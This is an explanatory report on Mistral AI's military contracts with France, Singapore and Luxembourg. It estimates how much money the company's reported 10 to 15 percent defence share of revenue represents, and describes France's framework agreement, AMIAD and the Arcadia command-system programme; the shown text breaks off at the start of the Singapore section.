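# Mistral's military contracts with France, Singapore and Luxembourg

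## What did Mistral say about its military work in May 2026?

On 28 May 2026 the news agency AFP reported that defence made up 10 to 15 percent of Mistral AI's revenue, and it named the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg as customers. Mistral is a French company that sells large language models to banks, manufacturers and governments. These models are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, which lets them answer questions, summarise, translate and write code. Three French researchers, Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, founded the company in Paris on 28 April 2023 after working at Google DeepMind and Meta, and Mensch is its chief executive.

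### What Mistral sells

On 12 May 2026, sixteen days before the AFP report, Mensch gave a fairly full account of the business under oath to a French parliamentary committee of inquiry into the country's dependence on foreign digital suppliers. In the committee's record, the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he describes starting with about fifteen people in France and England, most of them researchers. The founders believed that a few American firms were about to form an oligopoly, and they gave models away to break into the market.

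A trained model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker. Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, which has roughly seven billion weights, on 27 September 2023 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and pass on the files. The company has since released the weights of some models and kept others private. In October 2026 it published the weights of its flagship, the trillion-weight Mistral Large 4, which customers can run on their own machines. This matters to a defence ministry because a model on its own disks keeps working if the supplier fails, changes owners or falls out with the government.

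An army could in principle download one of the Apache-licensed models and pay Mistral nothing. Mistral charges mostly for the work and software around the models, and Mensch told the committee that the company earns money in two ways.

Mistral runs its hosted models on its own computers and charges customers by the token, which can be a few letters of a word, a digit or a few pixels of an image. Mensch said one of its models costs one euro per million tokens sent in and three euros per million tokens returned.

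The other route is for Mistral to install its software on computers that the customer owns or controls, which the industry calls on-premises. The customer pays for its own processors and storage, and Mistral charges a licence fee and bills for engineers to fit the system to the organisation. That can include fine-tuning, which means further training an existing model on the customer's own data. Much of the installed software is a platform for AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly plan steps, use software tools and read the results until a task is done. TIME (2026) reported that on-premises use appeals to companies and governments that do not want sensitive data to leave the building.

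Mistral's French military business appears to use software installed on the customer's own infrastructure. When the armed forces ministry announced its agreement with Mistral in January 2026, the company said that its products would run on France's infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models on defence data, according to CNA's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*. Per-token charges rise and fall with use, but a licence fee need not, so outsiders can learn little from an army's on-premises licence revenue about how many soldiers use the software or how often.

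Mensch told the committee that Mistral had 1,000 staff, was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026 and aimed for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year. France accounted for about 30 percent of sales and Europe for 75 percent. He put the company's valuation at €12 billion. In September 2026, investors led by Samsung Electronics put in €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, according to Orrick (2026), the law firm that advised Mistral on the deal. Lunden (2026), in *France’s Mistral raises €3B for AI with an accent on sovereignty*, reported that the company was by then active in 20 countries and worked with more than 125 large enterprises. She also listed the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg among the new investors, so one of the three states that AFP had named as military customers now owns a small part of Mistral.

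### The disclosure of 28 May

Mistral discussed its military work at the AI Now Summit, its first conference, held at the Carrousel du Louvre in Paris. A photograph in the Oman Observer's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* shows the three founders giving the opening address. The company's own announcements that day were mainly about industry. It presented Airbus and BMW as new customers and promised a new data centre at Les Ulis, near Paris.

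Reporters asked Mensch about *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical Pope Leo XIV had published three days earlier, which called for AI to be disarmed and for humans to control any lethal use of it. The Next Web's *Mistral’s Arthur Mensch directly rebuts Pope Leo on AI in warfare* (2026) described Mensch's reply as one of the most direct from any company. RTÉ's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026) quoted him as telling reporters, "We're all for peace," before he argued that Europe needs its own capabilities because threatening adversaries already use AI.

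Mensch also spoke to AFP on the sidelines of the conference. The resulting story, *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026), took its headline from his view that decisions about use belong to the defence customer. AFP also reported that Mistral's defence activities "account for between 10 and 15 percent of revenue" and that the company has "active contracts for the French, Singaporean and Luxembourg armed forces".

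AFP wrote that sentence in its own words and did not attribute it to Mensch, though the number almost certainly came from the company. AFP did not say what period the percentage covers, what Mistral counts as defence, or how the money is divided among customers. The agency disclosed that it has a commercial agreement with Mistral, whose chatbot uses AFP articles to answer questions. Nothing in the story suggests that this agreement affected the figure.

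AFP described three military uses for Mistral's software. Two came from Mensch, who said the agent platform, which can pull together large amounts of data from different sources, was "very useful in a military headquarters" and for tactical coordination on the battlefield. AFP also wrote that smaller Mistral models "could be built into weapons systems" or other equipment such as drones, but it did not attribute this to Mensch or report that any of the three armed forces had done it.

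Mensch had been more emphatic on 12 May, when he told the parliamentary committee that AI was now at the heart of armies' operations centres, as a tool for battlefield decisions and intelligence. He also argued that Europe had to deploy it in autonomous systems, because the Russian army was using it in drones on a massive scale and Europe would not deter anyone without AI-enabled countermeasures. These claims were about armies in general, and he told the committee much less about Mistral's own customers. He said the company works with the French armed forces ministry and with allies of France, and that export controls apply because the technology is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications.

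On the same day, Airbus (2026), which makes arms as well as airliners, announced that it would buy licences for Mistral's full range of products and could install them on-premises, in trusted clouds or elsewhere. Its examples for defence were modest. It listed an assistant for writing code and help with cyber investigations among "potential areas for collaboration", some of which had already begun. Airbus did not state how long the agreement runs, but AFP reported five years, as did Berthelot and Mackenzie in *Mistral signs Airbus and BMW as it brings AI to manufacturing*, written for Bloomberg. Berthelot and Mackenzie added that the companies had not disclosed financial terms. They listed commercial aircraft, helicopters and space as the areas covered, while AFP wrote that the deal includes Airbus's defence operations, which Airbus's own announcement confirms. In November 2026 Airbus extended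 the cooperation to cybersecurity, according to La Lettre's *Airbus décline son accord avec Mistral AI dans la cybersécurité* (2026).

### Whose money is in the 10 to 15 percent?

AFP reported that defence activities bring in 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue and that the company has active contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. AFP's sentence joins these facts with the word "with", so a hurried reader could conclude that the three countries together pay that share, but AFP did not write that and there are reasons to doubt it.

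"Defence activities" can cover more than contracts with armies, including sales to arms companies and joint development with them, and Mistral works with such companies. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company that puts AI into Eurofighter jets and has supported drone operations in Ukraine. The Next Web describes joint work on models that combine vision, language and action for new defence systems, but it gives no terms, so it is unclear how much money, if any, the partnership brings Mistral. Airbus is unlikely to have contributed much to a percentage published on the day its deal was announced, but some of its payments may well count as defence revenue in later years. AFP did not say that the three armed forces were Mistral's only military customers, and The Next Web reported that Mistral had been pitching for defence contracts with several European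 governments.

Mensch's testimony allows a rough check of whether all of Mistral's defence revenue comes from states. On 12 May he said from memory that public orders worldwide made up 20 percent of software revenue, and French public orders 10 percent. If all defence revenue came from states, it would account for between half and three quarters of public orders, or more if total revenue is larger than software revenue. The rest would have to cover all the civilian public customers Mensch named, including the French employment agency France Travail, the state-owned Caisse des dépôts and Luxembourg's central administration. That is possible, since Mensch also complained that French central government had been slow to adopt the technology. The figures are easier to reconcile if some defence revenue comes from companies, but the estimates are too loose to support a firmer conclusion.

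Particle News' *Mistral AI accelerates industrial rollout and confirms defence work at Paris summit* (2026) blurred this distinction. It reported that Mensch had confirmed that "defence contracts make up about 10–15% of revenue". AFP had written that sentence in its own voice, without attributing it to Mensch, and had used "activities" rather than "contracts". A reader who has heard only of the contracts with three armed forces is likely to conclude that those contracts account for the whole share. Anyone who then splits the percentage among France, Singapore and Luxembourg is relying on a statement that AFP never made.

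An "active" contract is one that is in force, which does not necessarily mean that soldiers are using anything supplied under it. The French contract is a framework agreement, which fixes terms in advance so that many public bodies can place orders under it, and its signature does not show how much they order. The Insider, citing the French trade magazine L'Usine Nouvelle, reported in *Минобороны Франции заключило трехлетний контракт с ИИ-стартапом Mistral AI* that the agreement runs for three years and that the ministry had not disclosed the sum. Lunden raised a similar doubt about Mistral's business in general when she wrote about the September funding round, saying that supporting a customer's "transformation", as the company calls it, is not the same as a full-scale implementation.

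### The known agreements

The month given below for the Luxembourg partnership and the day France awarded its framework agreement come from Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*, a secondary source. The ministry announced the French agreement about three weeks after the award. AFP confirmed in May 2026 that Mistral had an active contract with Singapore but did not say when it began. The agreements with Helsing and Airbus are included because they may contribute to defence revenue, though neither company is an armed force.

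| Date | Partner | Agreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Helsing | Joint work on models for defence systems | The Next Web |
| March 2025 | French armed forces ministry | Cooperation agreement | CNA |
| June 2025 | Luxembourg government | Strategic partnership involving the defence ministry | Sacra |
| 16 December 2025 | French armed forces ministry | Framework agreement, announced on 8 January 2026 | Sacra |
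| By May 2026 | Singapore's armed forces | Active contract, start date not given | AFP |
| 28 May 2026 | Airbus | Five-year partnership that includes defence | AFP |
| November 2026 | Airbus | Extension to cybersecurity | La Lettre |

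## How much money is 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue?

No price has been found for any of Mistral's contracts with the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg, so outsiders have to work from 10 to 15 percent of the company's total revenue. For 2026, that is probably between €60 million and €100 million from all defence customers together, if the share hasn't changed since May. The range is wide partly because Mistral usually reports annualised revenue, and a company growing this fast books much less in a year than its latest annualised figure.

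The French, Luxembourg or EU procurement registers, where public buyers list the contracts they have signed, may still contain an award notice with a contract value. But the French contract is a framework agreement, and a notice for one usually gives an estimate or a ceiling for all the orders that might follow, which can be far more than the ministry ever spends.

### Which revenue figure to use

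Mensch told the Financial Times on 11 February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue was "north of $400 million", up from $20 million a year earlier. According to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*, that figure is the previous month's sales multiplied by twelve, so Mistral's January sales were a little over $33 million. Ten to 15 percent of $400 million is $40 million to $60 million a year.

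Mistral also has a target of one billion for 2026, but accounts differ on the currency and on whether the target is revenue or annual recurring revenue. At Davos in January, Mensch said he was aiming for more than €1 billion in revenue, according to Journal de l'Économie's *Mistral AI vise le milliard d’euros de chiffre d’affaires en 2026* (2026), which did not describe the figure as annualised. Three weeks later the goal was $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. In his sworn testimony of 12 May, Mensch spoke of "1 milliard de revenus" by the end of the year, and the Assemblée nationale record gives no currency and does not describe the figure as annualised.

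Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, gave the most recent figure to AFP when the company raised €3 billion in September. Alliancy's *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour garder de l'élan* reports him saying that Mistral is on track for €1 billion in annualised revenue, meaning revenue extrapolated from recent sales. Other accounts give the target in dollars. Mint's *Mistral’s €3 billion open AI bet* reported that the company expected recurring revenue to exceed $1 billion in 2026, and Lunden wrote that Mensch had projected revenue above $1 billion. At the exchange rate used in CNA's *Mistral defends military AI, expands data centres* (2026), about $1.15 to the euro, $1 billion is roughly €870 million. Defence would then bring in €87 million to €131 million a year, compared with €100 million to €150 million if revenue were €1 billion.

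Only Bergqvist's reading of the target fits the February figure. To book a full €1 billion in 2026, starting from about €29 million in January, Mistral would have to increase its sales by nearly 18 percent every month. By December its annualised revenue would be about €2.1 billion, twice what Bergqvist described.

### Why annualised revenue runs ahead of the money

An annualised figure multiplies the latest month's revenue by twelve. That works for a company with flat sales, but Mistral's were growing so quickly that it earned much less in most months of the year than in the last.

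If Mistral's annualised revenue grows at a steady rate from $400 million in January 2026 to €1 billion in December, its monthly sales rise by about 10 percent a month, from €29 million to €83 million, and total about €620 million for the year. If sales rise by the same amount each month instead, the total is about €675 million. In both cases, revenue for the year is around two thirds of the €1 billion annualised figure.

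The gap was wider in 2025. If annualised revenue grew steadily from $20 million to $400 million, Mistral booked only about $110 million during the year, or a little under €100 million. Journal de l'Économie confirms only that revenue in 2025 was far below a billion.

The table shows how much the 10 to 15 percent defence share would be for each possible revenue figure. The rows marked as estimates are calculated by assuming steady percentage growth between the figures Mistral has given.

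| Revenue base | Where it comes from | Revenue | Defence at 10% | Defence at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booked in 2025 | Estimate | €100 million | €10 million | €15 million |
| Annualised, January 2026 | Mensch, who said over $400 million | €350 million | €35 million | €52 million |
| Annualised, May 2026 | Estimate | €510 million | €51 million | €77 million |
| Booked in 2026 | Estimate | €620 million | €62 million | €93 million |
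| Annualised, end of 2026 | Company target | €1 billion | €100 million | €150 million |

The lowest and highest rows differ by a factor of ten, though both use the same percentage. Boursorama's *IA et défense* (2026) carries AFP's French story, in which defence activities "représentent aujourd'hui" (today represent) 10 to 15 percent of revenue. The word "aujourd'hui" suggests, though only weakly, that the figure refers to recent sales rather than the 2025 accounts. The May row, in which defence brings in €4 million to €6 million a month, is therefore probably closest to what the company meant.

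Even that is uncertain, because military customers may not pay evenly. A ministry might pay a yearly licence fee all at once, or pay for engineers' work when it is finished. Multiplying revenue from a month with such a payment by twelve would overstate the year's revenue. Companies also tend to leave one-off work out of "recurring" revenue, and fitting a model to an army's own data may well count as one-off work.

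Defence revenue of €62 million to €93 million in 2026 would cover less than a tenth of the €1 billion Mensch said Mistral was spending on research and development that year. Lunden found it unclear whether Mistral makes a profit.

### The share since May

Mistral's September funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, does not include the company's revenue or the share that comes from defence. The percentage from May is the latest known, and there is some reason to think it has changed since then.

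In July, Microsoft (2026) announced a "multibillion dollar commitment" to use computing capacity that Mistral is building in Europe. ChannelNews' *Microsoft prêt à engager plusieurs milliards de dollars* described this mainly as a contract to use infrastructure, which should bring Mistral revenue, and noted that the companies had not disclosed the exact amount or duration. For illustration, a $2 billion deal over five years would add $400 million a year, as much as Mistral's entire annualised revenue at the start of 2026. The defence share of revenue would then fall sharply, even if every army paid more than before.

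Mensch told the parliamentary committee that a gigawatt of well-run computing capacity can bring in about 20 billion a year. At that rate, 50 megawatts would bring in a billion, and Mistral wants 200 megawatts by the end of 2027. Renting out bare capacity presumably earns less than selling finished AI services, but the defence share of revenue could still shrink quickly as the data centres open. Applying 10 to 15 percent to Mistral's 2027 revenue would therefore probably overstate what armies pay.

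### Does the share fit Mensch's sworn testimony?

Mensch estimated from memory that public buyers worldwide supplied 20 percent of software revenue, and French public buyers 10 percent. If states paid for all of Mistral's defence work, it would make up half to three quarters of sales to public buyers worldwide. At the May estimate, that leaves a total of €26 million to €51 million a year from all civilian public customers, including the German, Greek and Estonian governments, which The Decoder lists among Mistral's partners. That is a small sum for so many customers, but it is possible if many of them are still running trials.

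The French figure sets a stricter limit, because if French public bodies account for 10 percent of revenue, the armed forces ministry cannot account for more than that. So if defence is 15 percent of revenue, at least a third of it comes from foreign governments or from companies. If defence is 10 percent, the ministry could in theory supply nearly all of it, but only if civilian French bodies pay Mistral almost nothing.

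Mensch limited his figure for public orders to "the software side", so defence could equal an even larger share of those orders. He did not tell the committee how much of Mistral's total revenue comes from software. If software brought in 80 percent, public software orders would be 16 percent of total revenue, and defence would equal between 63 and 94 percent of them. If software brought in less than 75 percent, defence at the 15 percent level would exceed all public software orders.

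### What could reconcile the figures

The simplest explanation is that companies supply part of the defence revenue, as Helsing may already do and Airbus may in later years.

Public money can also reach Mistral through an arms company. If a ministry hires a large contractor that then pays Mistral, Mistral may well record a sale to a private customer. Such payments could come from Arcadia, a French military AI programme for command and control that brings Mistral together with the defence groups Thales and Safran. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that Arcadia had failed to win European funding by October because it was for the time being "deemed too typically French".

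Mistral may also use a different base for each percentage. AFP's figure is a share of total revenue, while Mensch's figure for the public share covers only software. An army's bill can include engineers' time and the training of models on its own data, which Mensch may not have counted as software. If he left them out, the ministry could be paying more than the 10 percent limit suggests.

Then there is plain imprecision, which I would not underrate in numbers given from memory.

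The reported European share of revenue shows how imprecise such figures can be. The Decoder put it at around 60 percent in February, and Mensch put it at 75 percent in May. If both figures were exact, Mistral's annualised sales outside Europe would have fallen from about €140 million to under €130 million while the company's total grew by nearly half. That is hard to reconcile with the strong demand in Asia, the Middle East and North America that Bergqvist described in September. An error of similar size in the public share would remove most of the difficulty. If public buyers made up 25 percent of revenue, defence would be 40 to 60 percent of their orders.

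### How much could each country be paying?

Mensch's percentages set upper limits for the three states, though these are only as precise as his testimony. At the May estimate of €510 million in annualised revenue, French public orders come to at most about €51 million a year, including orders from civilian public bodies as well as the armed forces ministry. Public orders from all other countries also come to at most about €51 million, including those from Singapore's and Luxembourg's armed forces and from civilian governments.

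There is no matching lower limit on what each of the three armed forces pays. Some of the defence revenue may come from companies, and that share is unknown, so any one force could be paying very little. Dividing the total by three would only be a guess at what each pays.

Mensch told the committee that Mistral had "significant" framework contracts with Luxembourg, but his example was the central administration's use of Mistral's software, so much of that money may be civilian. He gave no figure for Singapore. Its payments are presumably part of the quarter of revenue that comes from outside Europe, which also includes all of Mistral's sales in the United States and the rest of Asia.

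## What has France bought?

France has bought the right to order Mistral's models, software and services for three years. Nearly every part of the armed forces ministry and several public research bodies can place orders, and everything has to run on French infrastructure. The amount they have ordered is not public. By autumn 2026, Mistral's models were reportedly helping to draft arms contracts and plan naval missions. Mistral was also one of the companies developing Arcadia, a command system that France wants to offer its allies as an alternative to American software.

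### The protocol of March 2025

The first formal step was a protocol between Mistral and AMIAD, the ministry's agency for defence AI, on 4 March 2025. AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, and Mistral's chief scientist, Guillaume Lample, signed it at the opening of the agency's new research centre in Palaiseau, south of Paris.

The Ministère des Armées said in *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025) that AMIAD and Mistral would do joint research on robotics, automation, models small enough to be built into equipment, and multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. They would also "industrialise" certain products for French defence, which presumably means turning research software into something soldiers and officials can use every day.

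None of this was a purchase. The ministry gave no price, quantity or delivery date, and still wrote of a "future partnership". The same release did include a figure of €15 million for a defence institute building on the campus of the École polytechnique, so the ministry was willing to disclose spending when it had some to announce. Sébastien Lecornu, the minister at the time, also assigned AMIAD to develop autonomous robots that work as a pack.

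The research was apparently still going on in April 2026, four months after France awarded the framework agreement. In *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026), Mistral AI listed almost the same subjects as the ministry had thirteen months earlier, and named no model, robot or product that had come out of the work.

### The framework agreement

AMIAD notified the framework agreement on 16 December 2025, meaning that it sent Mistral the signed contract and the agreement took effect. The date comes from Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, which drew on the ministry's release of 8 January 2026. If the agreement's three-year term runs from notification, it will expire in December 2028.

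CNA reported that the ministry's armed forces, directorates, services and affiliated public bodies can all use the agreement. The affiliated bodies include the aerospace laboratory ONERA, the naval charting service SHOM, and the atomic energy commission CEA, which does civilian research and designs France's nuclear warheads. Both civilian and military staff are to have access, according to The Insider. These accounts don't show that the CEA, for example, has ordered anything or uses Mistral's models in its weapons work.

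They can order AI models, software and services, and Mistral has also promised to fine-tune models on defence data. The ministry requires everything to run on French infrastructure. A private data centre in France would meet that condition for ordinary documents, but secret material would need the ministry's own machines.

The Insider gives four possible uses: transcribing speech, translating, helping staff analyse documents, and improving the ministry's own models. The first three are office tasks that many of Mistral's civilian customers could also use it for. The fourth is more specific to the ministry, because it had been building AI for its own staff for several years before it signed with Mistral.

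Army Recognition suggests more military uses, including working through captured documents, searching maintenance libraries and making scanned field reports searchable. The site says it inferred these from the scope of the agreement and Mistral's range of products, so they are only possible uses. Its headline, that France "deploys Mistral AI across military", goes further than the evidence, since the ministry had only made it possible for the whole military to order the software.

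### Who does the buying

AMIAD began work on 1 May 2024, shortly after the ministry published its strategy for defence AI, and reports directly to the minister. The Ministère des Armées gave it unusually wide powers in *Instruction relative à l'organisation et au fonctionnement de l'agence ministérielle pour l'intelligence* (2024). Its director can sign defence contracts himself and acts as the ministry's technical authority on AI. His staff can build AI services or pay others to do so, and they evaluate outside products and certify defence AI.

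The agency that manages the Mistral agreement may therefore also judge whether Mistral's software is good enough, and can build a competing product if it is not. Letting a buyer evaluate its own purchase carries a risk, but France, unlike many customers of AI companies, has engineers who can check a supplier's claims.

A newer instruction has revised how AMIAD works. It is dated 8 January 2026, according to *Les drones, la lutte anti-drones et l’usage de l’intelligence artificielle*, a report by senators Le Gleut, Conway-Mouret and Blanc (2026) for the French Senate's defence committee. The ministry announced the Mistral agreement on the same day.

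AMIAD has grown quickly but is still small. In October 2024 the Ministère des Armées (2024) said the agency's hundredth engineer was about to arrive. By March 2026 it had 202 staff, 29 of them researchers, according to Le Gleut and colleagues, who expected more than 300 by 2027. AASSDN's *Innovation* (2026), a ministry text reprinted by an association of former French intelligence staff, gives a target of 300 recruits by the end of 2026. To meet that target, AMIAD would have to add about 11 people a month, slightly more than its average of about nine since it opened.

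According to the same text, the ministry has 400 uses for AI, or about two for every person at AMIAD. The ministry's fifteen data and AI centres can share the work, but having so many uses is still a good reason to buy general-purpose models rather than write a separate program for each task, because a language model that can summarise a maintenance log can usually summarise a legal opinion too.

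Army Recognition puts the ministry's AI funding at €130 million in the 2024 budget and says it is due to double by the end of the current military spending law, which covers 2024 to 2030. This money is for AI across the ministry, not just AMIAD, and it does not limit what Mistral can earn. Mensch's testimony implies that all French public bodies together pay Mistral at most about €51 million a year. If the armed forces paid all of that, it would equal nearly two fifths of the ministry's AI funding for 2024 and about a fifth of the doubled amount. The ministry also has to pay for robots, supercomputers and engineers, so it probably pays Mistral a good deal less than €51 million, though some orders may come out of other budgets.

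### A computer for secret data

For Mistral to fine-tune models on defence data, the ministry needs a site with enough computing power to train large models. Ordinary commercial data centres cannot hold military secrets.

In an interview published by the Ministère des Armées, Rondepierre said that his staff worked every day with large amounts of often highly sensitive data. They needed powerful computers cleared for classified information, and at the time the ministry had none. In October 2024 the ministry announced that it was acquiring one, which it described as Europe's largest classified computing capacity for AI.

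The supercomputer, Asgard, arrived in September 2025 at Mont-Valérien in Suresnes, just west of Paris. Le Gleut and colleagues write that it can train, evaluate and run models on data up to the level "Secret Spécial France", which covers secrets that France does not share with foreigners. They describe it as among the most powerful in the ministry, a more modest claim than the ministry's own.

AMIAD gave formal notice of the Mistral agreement about three months later. Asgard is the obvious place to fine-tune a Mistral model on secret data, but this is an inference. In the announcement quoted by CNA, Mistral referred to "France's own infrastructure" without naming Asgard.

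If France does use Asgard this way, a model trained on "Spécial France" material would presumably fall under the same restriction. Mistral could not then reuse that model for Singapore or Luxembourg, even if all three armed forces had started from the same commercial model.

Getting the data may be harder than finding the computer. AMIAD told the senators that it still collects much of its data by hand. Data that isn't openly available is often carried on physical media, and staff sometimes have to travel to a unit or a company to fetch it. Much of it is classified, which makes it harder to store and share. The senators found that units flying training drones often erase their recordings once they are no longer needed for the exercise. So the right to fine-tune on defence data may be less useful than it sounds for the first year or two, at least for anything beyond the ministry's own documents.

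### The assistant France already had

The ministry had a chatbot, GenIAl.intradef, before it had a contract with Mistral. Staff began getting access in December 2024, three months before the protocol. The chatbot runs on Intradef, the ministry's internal network, so that documents do not have to leave the network.

The Ministère des Armées (2025) announced the chatbot in February 2025 as a tool for all civilian and military staff. It answers questions, helps with writing, summarises and translates documents, transcribes speech and extracts text from images. *GenIAl.intradef* (Ministère des Armées, 2025) says a data and AI team in the ministry's administrative secretariat had been developing it since 2022. AMIAD produced a version of the chatbot's model that handles military vocabulary better. The ministry also planned specialised agents for particular professions.

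Neither account gives the number of users. The ministry opened the service gradually during the first quarter of 2025. Everyone was to have access, but that is little indication of how many people log in each week.

The ministry did not name the assistant's underlying model either, so it is unclear whether the assistant uses anything from Mistral. AMIAD could have adapted one of Mistral's Apache-licensed models from the start without a contract, but it could equally have used another developer's open model.

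The army also has its own model, Berthier, named after Napoleon's chief of staff. It helps staff officers summarise information, find operational data and draft possible courses of action, while commanders make the decisions. Defense News' *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026) describes it as a language model that the army developed itself. Armies and companies often say this of an existing model that they have trained further, so Berthier's origins are as uncertain as those of the ministry's chatbot.

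The ministry already had these tools for transcribing speech, translating documents and summarising reports when it signed the framework agreement, so for those tasks it was buying improvements or replacements. The most natural use of the contract may be to have Mistral's engineers help AMIAD improve an assistant that carries the ministry's name. Soldiers could then rely on Mistral's work without knowing it, and a count of people with Mistral accounts would miss them.

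### Uses reported since January 2026

The most specific account of how the French forces use Mistral's models came in October 2026, in Thierry's (2026) interview with Alain Droniou, the head of AMIAD's technical division, for the French technology site Numerama. The social media introduction to the article, *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*, lists three purposes for the partnership: drafting arms contracts, planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotic combat unit.

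AMIAD sorts military AI into office work, decision support and systems on board equipment, and Thierry's list has roughly one example of each. Drafting contracts is the least surprising use, because procurement produces long documents with a lot of standard wording, and a lawyer can check a draft before anyone signs it. Planning a naval mission is more consequential, because a mistake could send a ship to the wrong place or leave it short of fuel, but a planner can still correct the proposal before the ship sails.

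Pendragon is an experiment, so it cannot yet be in routine service. Le Gleut and colleagues report that the army's future combat command and AMIAD aim to have about twenty ground robots and drones working together by 2027. The ministry has the money for the current trials but had not decided what would follow them. It is also unclear what a Mistral model does in the unit. It might turn an officer's spoken order into a plan for the robots, or it might steer them, which is a very different task.

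The senators concluded in July 2026 that the French forces had begun to adopt AI but remained far from the scale they need. They also reported AMIAD's view that office tools, such as chat assistants and document processing, are the most widespread kind of AI. This suggests that the French military uses Mistral's models mostly for office work, and that operational uses are still few or experimental.

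### Arcadia

Arcadia is France's attempt to build its own command-and-control system, the software through which commanders see what is happening and direct their forces. France launched it in 2025 as an answer to the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which NATO adopted the same year. Both are meant to handle large volumes of data. Boursorama's *IA de défense*, an AFP explainer, quotes a senior French officer as saying there are 10 million data intercepts a minute on the Ukrainian front.

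The design has three layers. The bottom layer is a cloud, with large data centres in France and smaller servers that fit in a command post, a ship or a vehicle. The small servers can work alone when jamming cuts the connection or when a unit has to stay silent. The middle layer is Artemis IA, a platform that combines satellite images, electronic intercepts, maps and other data. French military intelligence has used it since 2023. The top layer consists of applications meant to share the operational picture, show video or help select targets. The ministry's digital commission, the Commissariat au numérique de défense, runs the programme.

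General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, told reporters in June 2026 that Arcadia was sturdier than Maven because its command posts connect to one another through servers in the field instead of depending on a distant central cloud. If the enemy destroys one post, the others can carry on. He also said that any manufacturer should be able to plug its software into Arcadia without owning the data.

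Justel's other complaint about Maven was that it had not adopted NATO's standards for linking national networks. Palantir disputed this, telling Defense News that Maven complied with the principles of those standards and that the company was working with NATO towards official certification. Compliance with principles is weaker than certification, so Palantir's reply does not settle the question, but Arcadia had not yet shown that it could do better in service.

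Mistral's role in Arcadia is unclear. Justel named the company as a partner alongside Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus, and the senators describe the four as a consortium, but neither explains what each company does. A language model would fit most naturally in the top layer, where it could summarise reports or let an officer question the data in plain French. Boursorama's explanation of Arcadia mentions the ministry's framework agreement with Mistral, so AMIAD may be able to supply Mistral's models to the programme without a separate contract, but the article does not confirm that it does.

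Justel said the army had already used Arcadia in the exercises Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, and would take it to a NATO exercise in Poland from 8 to 26 June 2026 to test how well it worked with allied systems. Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French officer who leads NATO's transformation command, said the first test of whether Arcadia and Maven could work side by side would take place in Latvia on 27 October. He described getting Palantir to open Maven to other companies' software as a battle.

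### Why Arcadia failed to win EU money

France presents Arcadia as a European alternative to Palantir. But La Lettre's *IA militaire* (2026) reported in mid-October that the programme looked too French beside the projects that did win European funding, each of which brought together about ten companies from several countries.

Germany had raised a similar objection a month earlier. Stanciuc (2026), in *Europe's Palantir rival has a Berlin problem*, reported that Politico had seen internal German notes expressing the fear that Arcadia would replace a dependency on the United States with one on France. According to mitk.am's *Գերմանիան վախենում է, որ Ֆրանսիայի մրցակից Palantir-ը կարող է նոր կախվածություն ստեղծել* (2026), which appears to be an Armenian translation of Politico's article, German officials wrote that Arcadia's data and technology came exclusively from French defence companies,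 and named Mistral, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. Airbus is an odd inclusion, since the German state owns part of it.

The officials wanted to exchange information with France so that a future German system could work with Arcadia, but they did not want cooperation to undermine Germany's own effort to build a data platform. In July, President Emmanuel Macron and Chancellor Friedrich Merz had agreed to explore a shared digital base for their armed forces. Their declaration mentioned Arcadia together with "comparable German solutions", which left Germany free to build its own.

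The reports do not show that Arcadia missed out on the money because of German opposition. But they do weaken Justel's claim in June that European partners had told him they chose Maven only because there was no alternative and would take a European one if it existed. In Berlin, at least, it mattered which European country the supplier came from. Mistral faces the same problem as it looks for other military customers in Europe, because its main selling point against American companies is that it is French.

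### Where Arcadia stands

France is going ahead without the European money. The ministry presented Arcadia to the press on 29 September 2026, about two weeks before news of the failed bid. The system will not enter service before the end of 2027, according to *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026). The ministry will start with basic services such as messaging and file sharing, and add logistics, targeting and other functions later.

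The companies do not yet know how they will divide the work. La Lettre's *Thales* (2026) reported on 6 October that the programme would cost billions of euros and that Thales was campaigning loudly for the contracts. Thales's rivals include Systematic, a Danish maker of command software, and the French data company ChapsVision. The armed forces want to keep the competition open. If Systematic won a large share, Arcadia would look less French the next time France applied for European money.

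Being among the early developers therefore does not guarantee Mistral a large part of the final programme. Even a small share could matter to a company of its size. One percent of a €2 billion programme, for example, would be €20 million, or between a fifth and a third of what Mistral probably earns from all its defence customers in 2026.

The framework agreement may also cover little of this, because it should expire in December 2028, only about a year after Arcadia's first services are due. If the schedule slips, the ministry may have to renew the agreement or choose a supplier again before Arcadia's more advanced functions are in use.

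## What has Singapore bought?

Singapore has bought Mistral's help in learning to build its own language models. Engineers from Mistral and DSO National Laboratories, Singapore's defence research laboratory, trained a new multilingual model together and have since started on smaller ones for machines in the field. Singapore also agreed to adapt Mistral's existing models for its armed forces. In 2026 its defence technology agency, DSTA, added joint research on AI agents and drone navigation. Neither side has published how many soldiers, if any, use the results.

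### The agreement of March 2025

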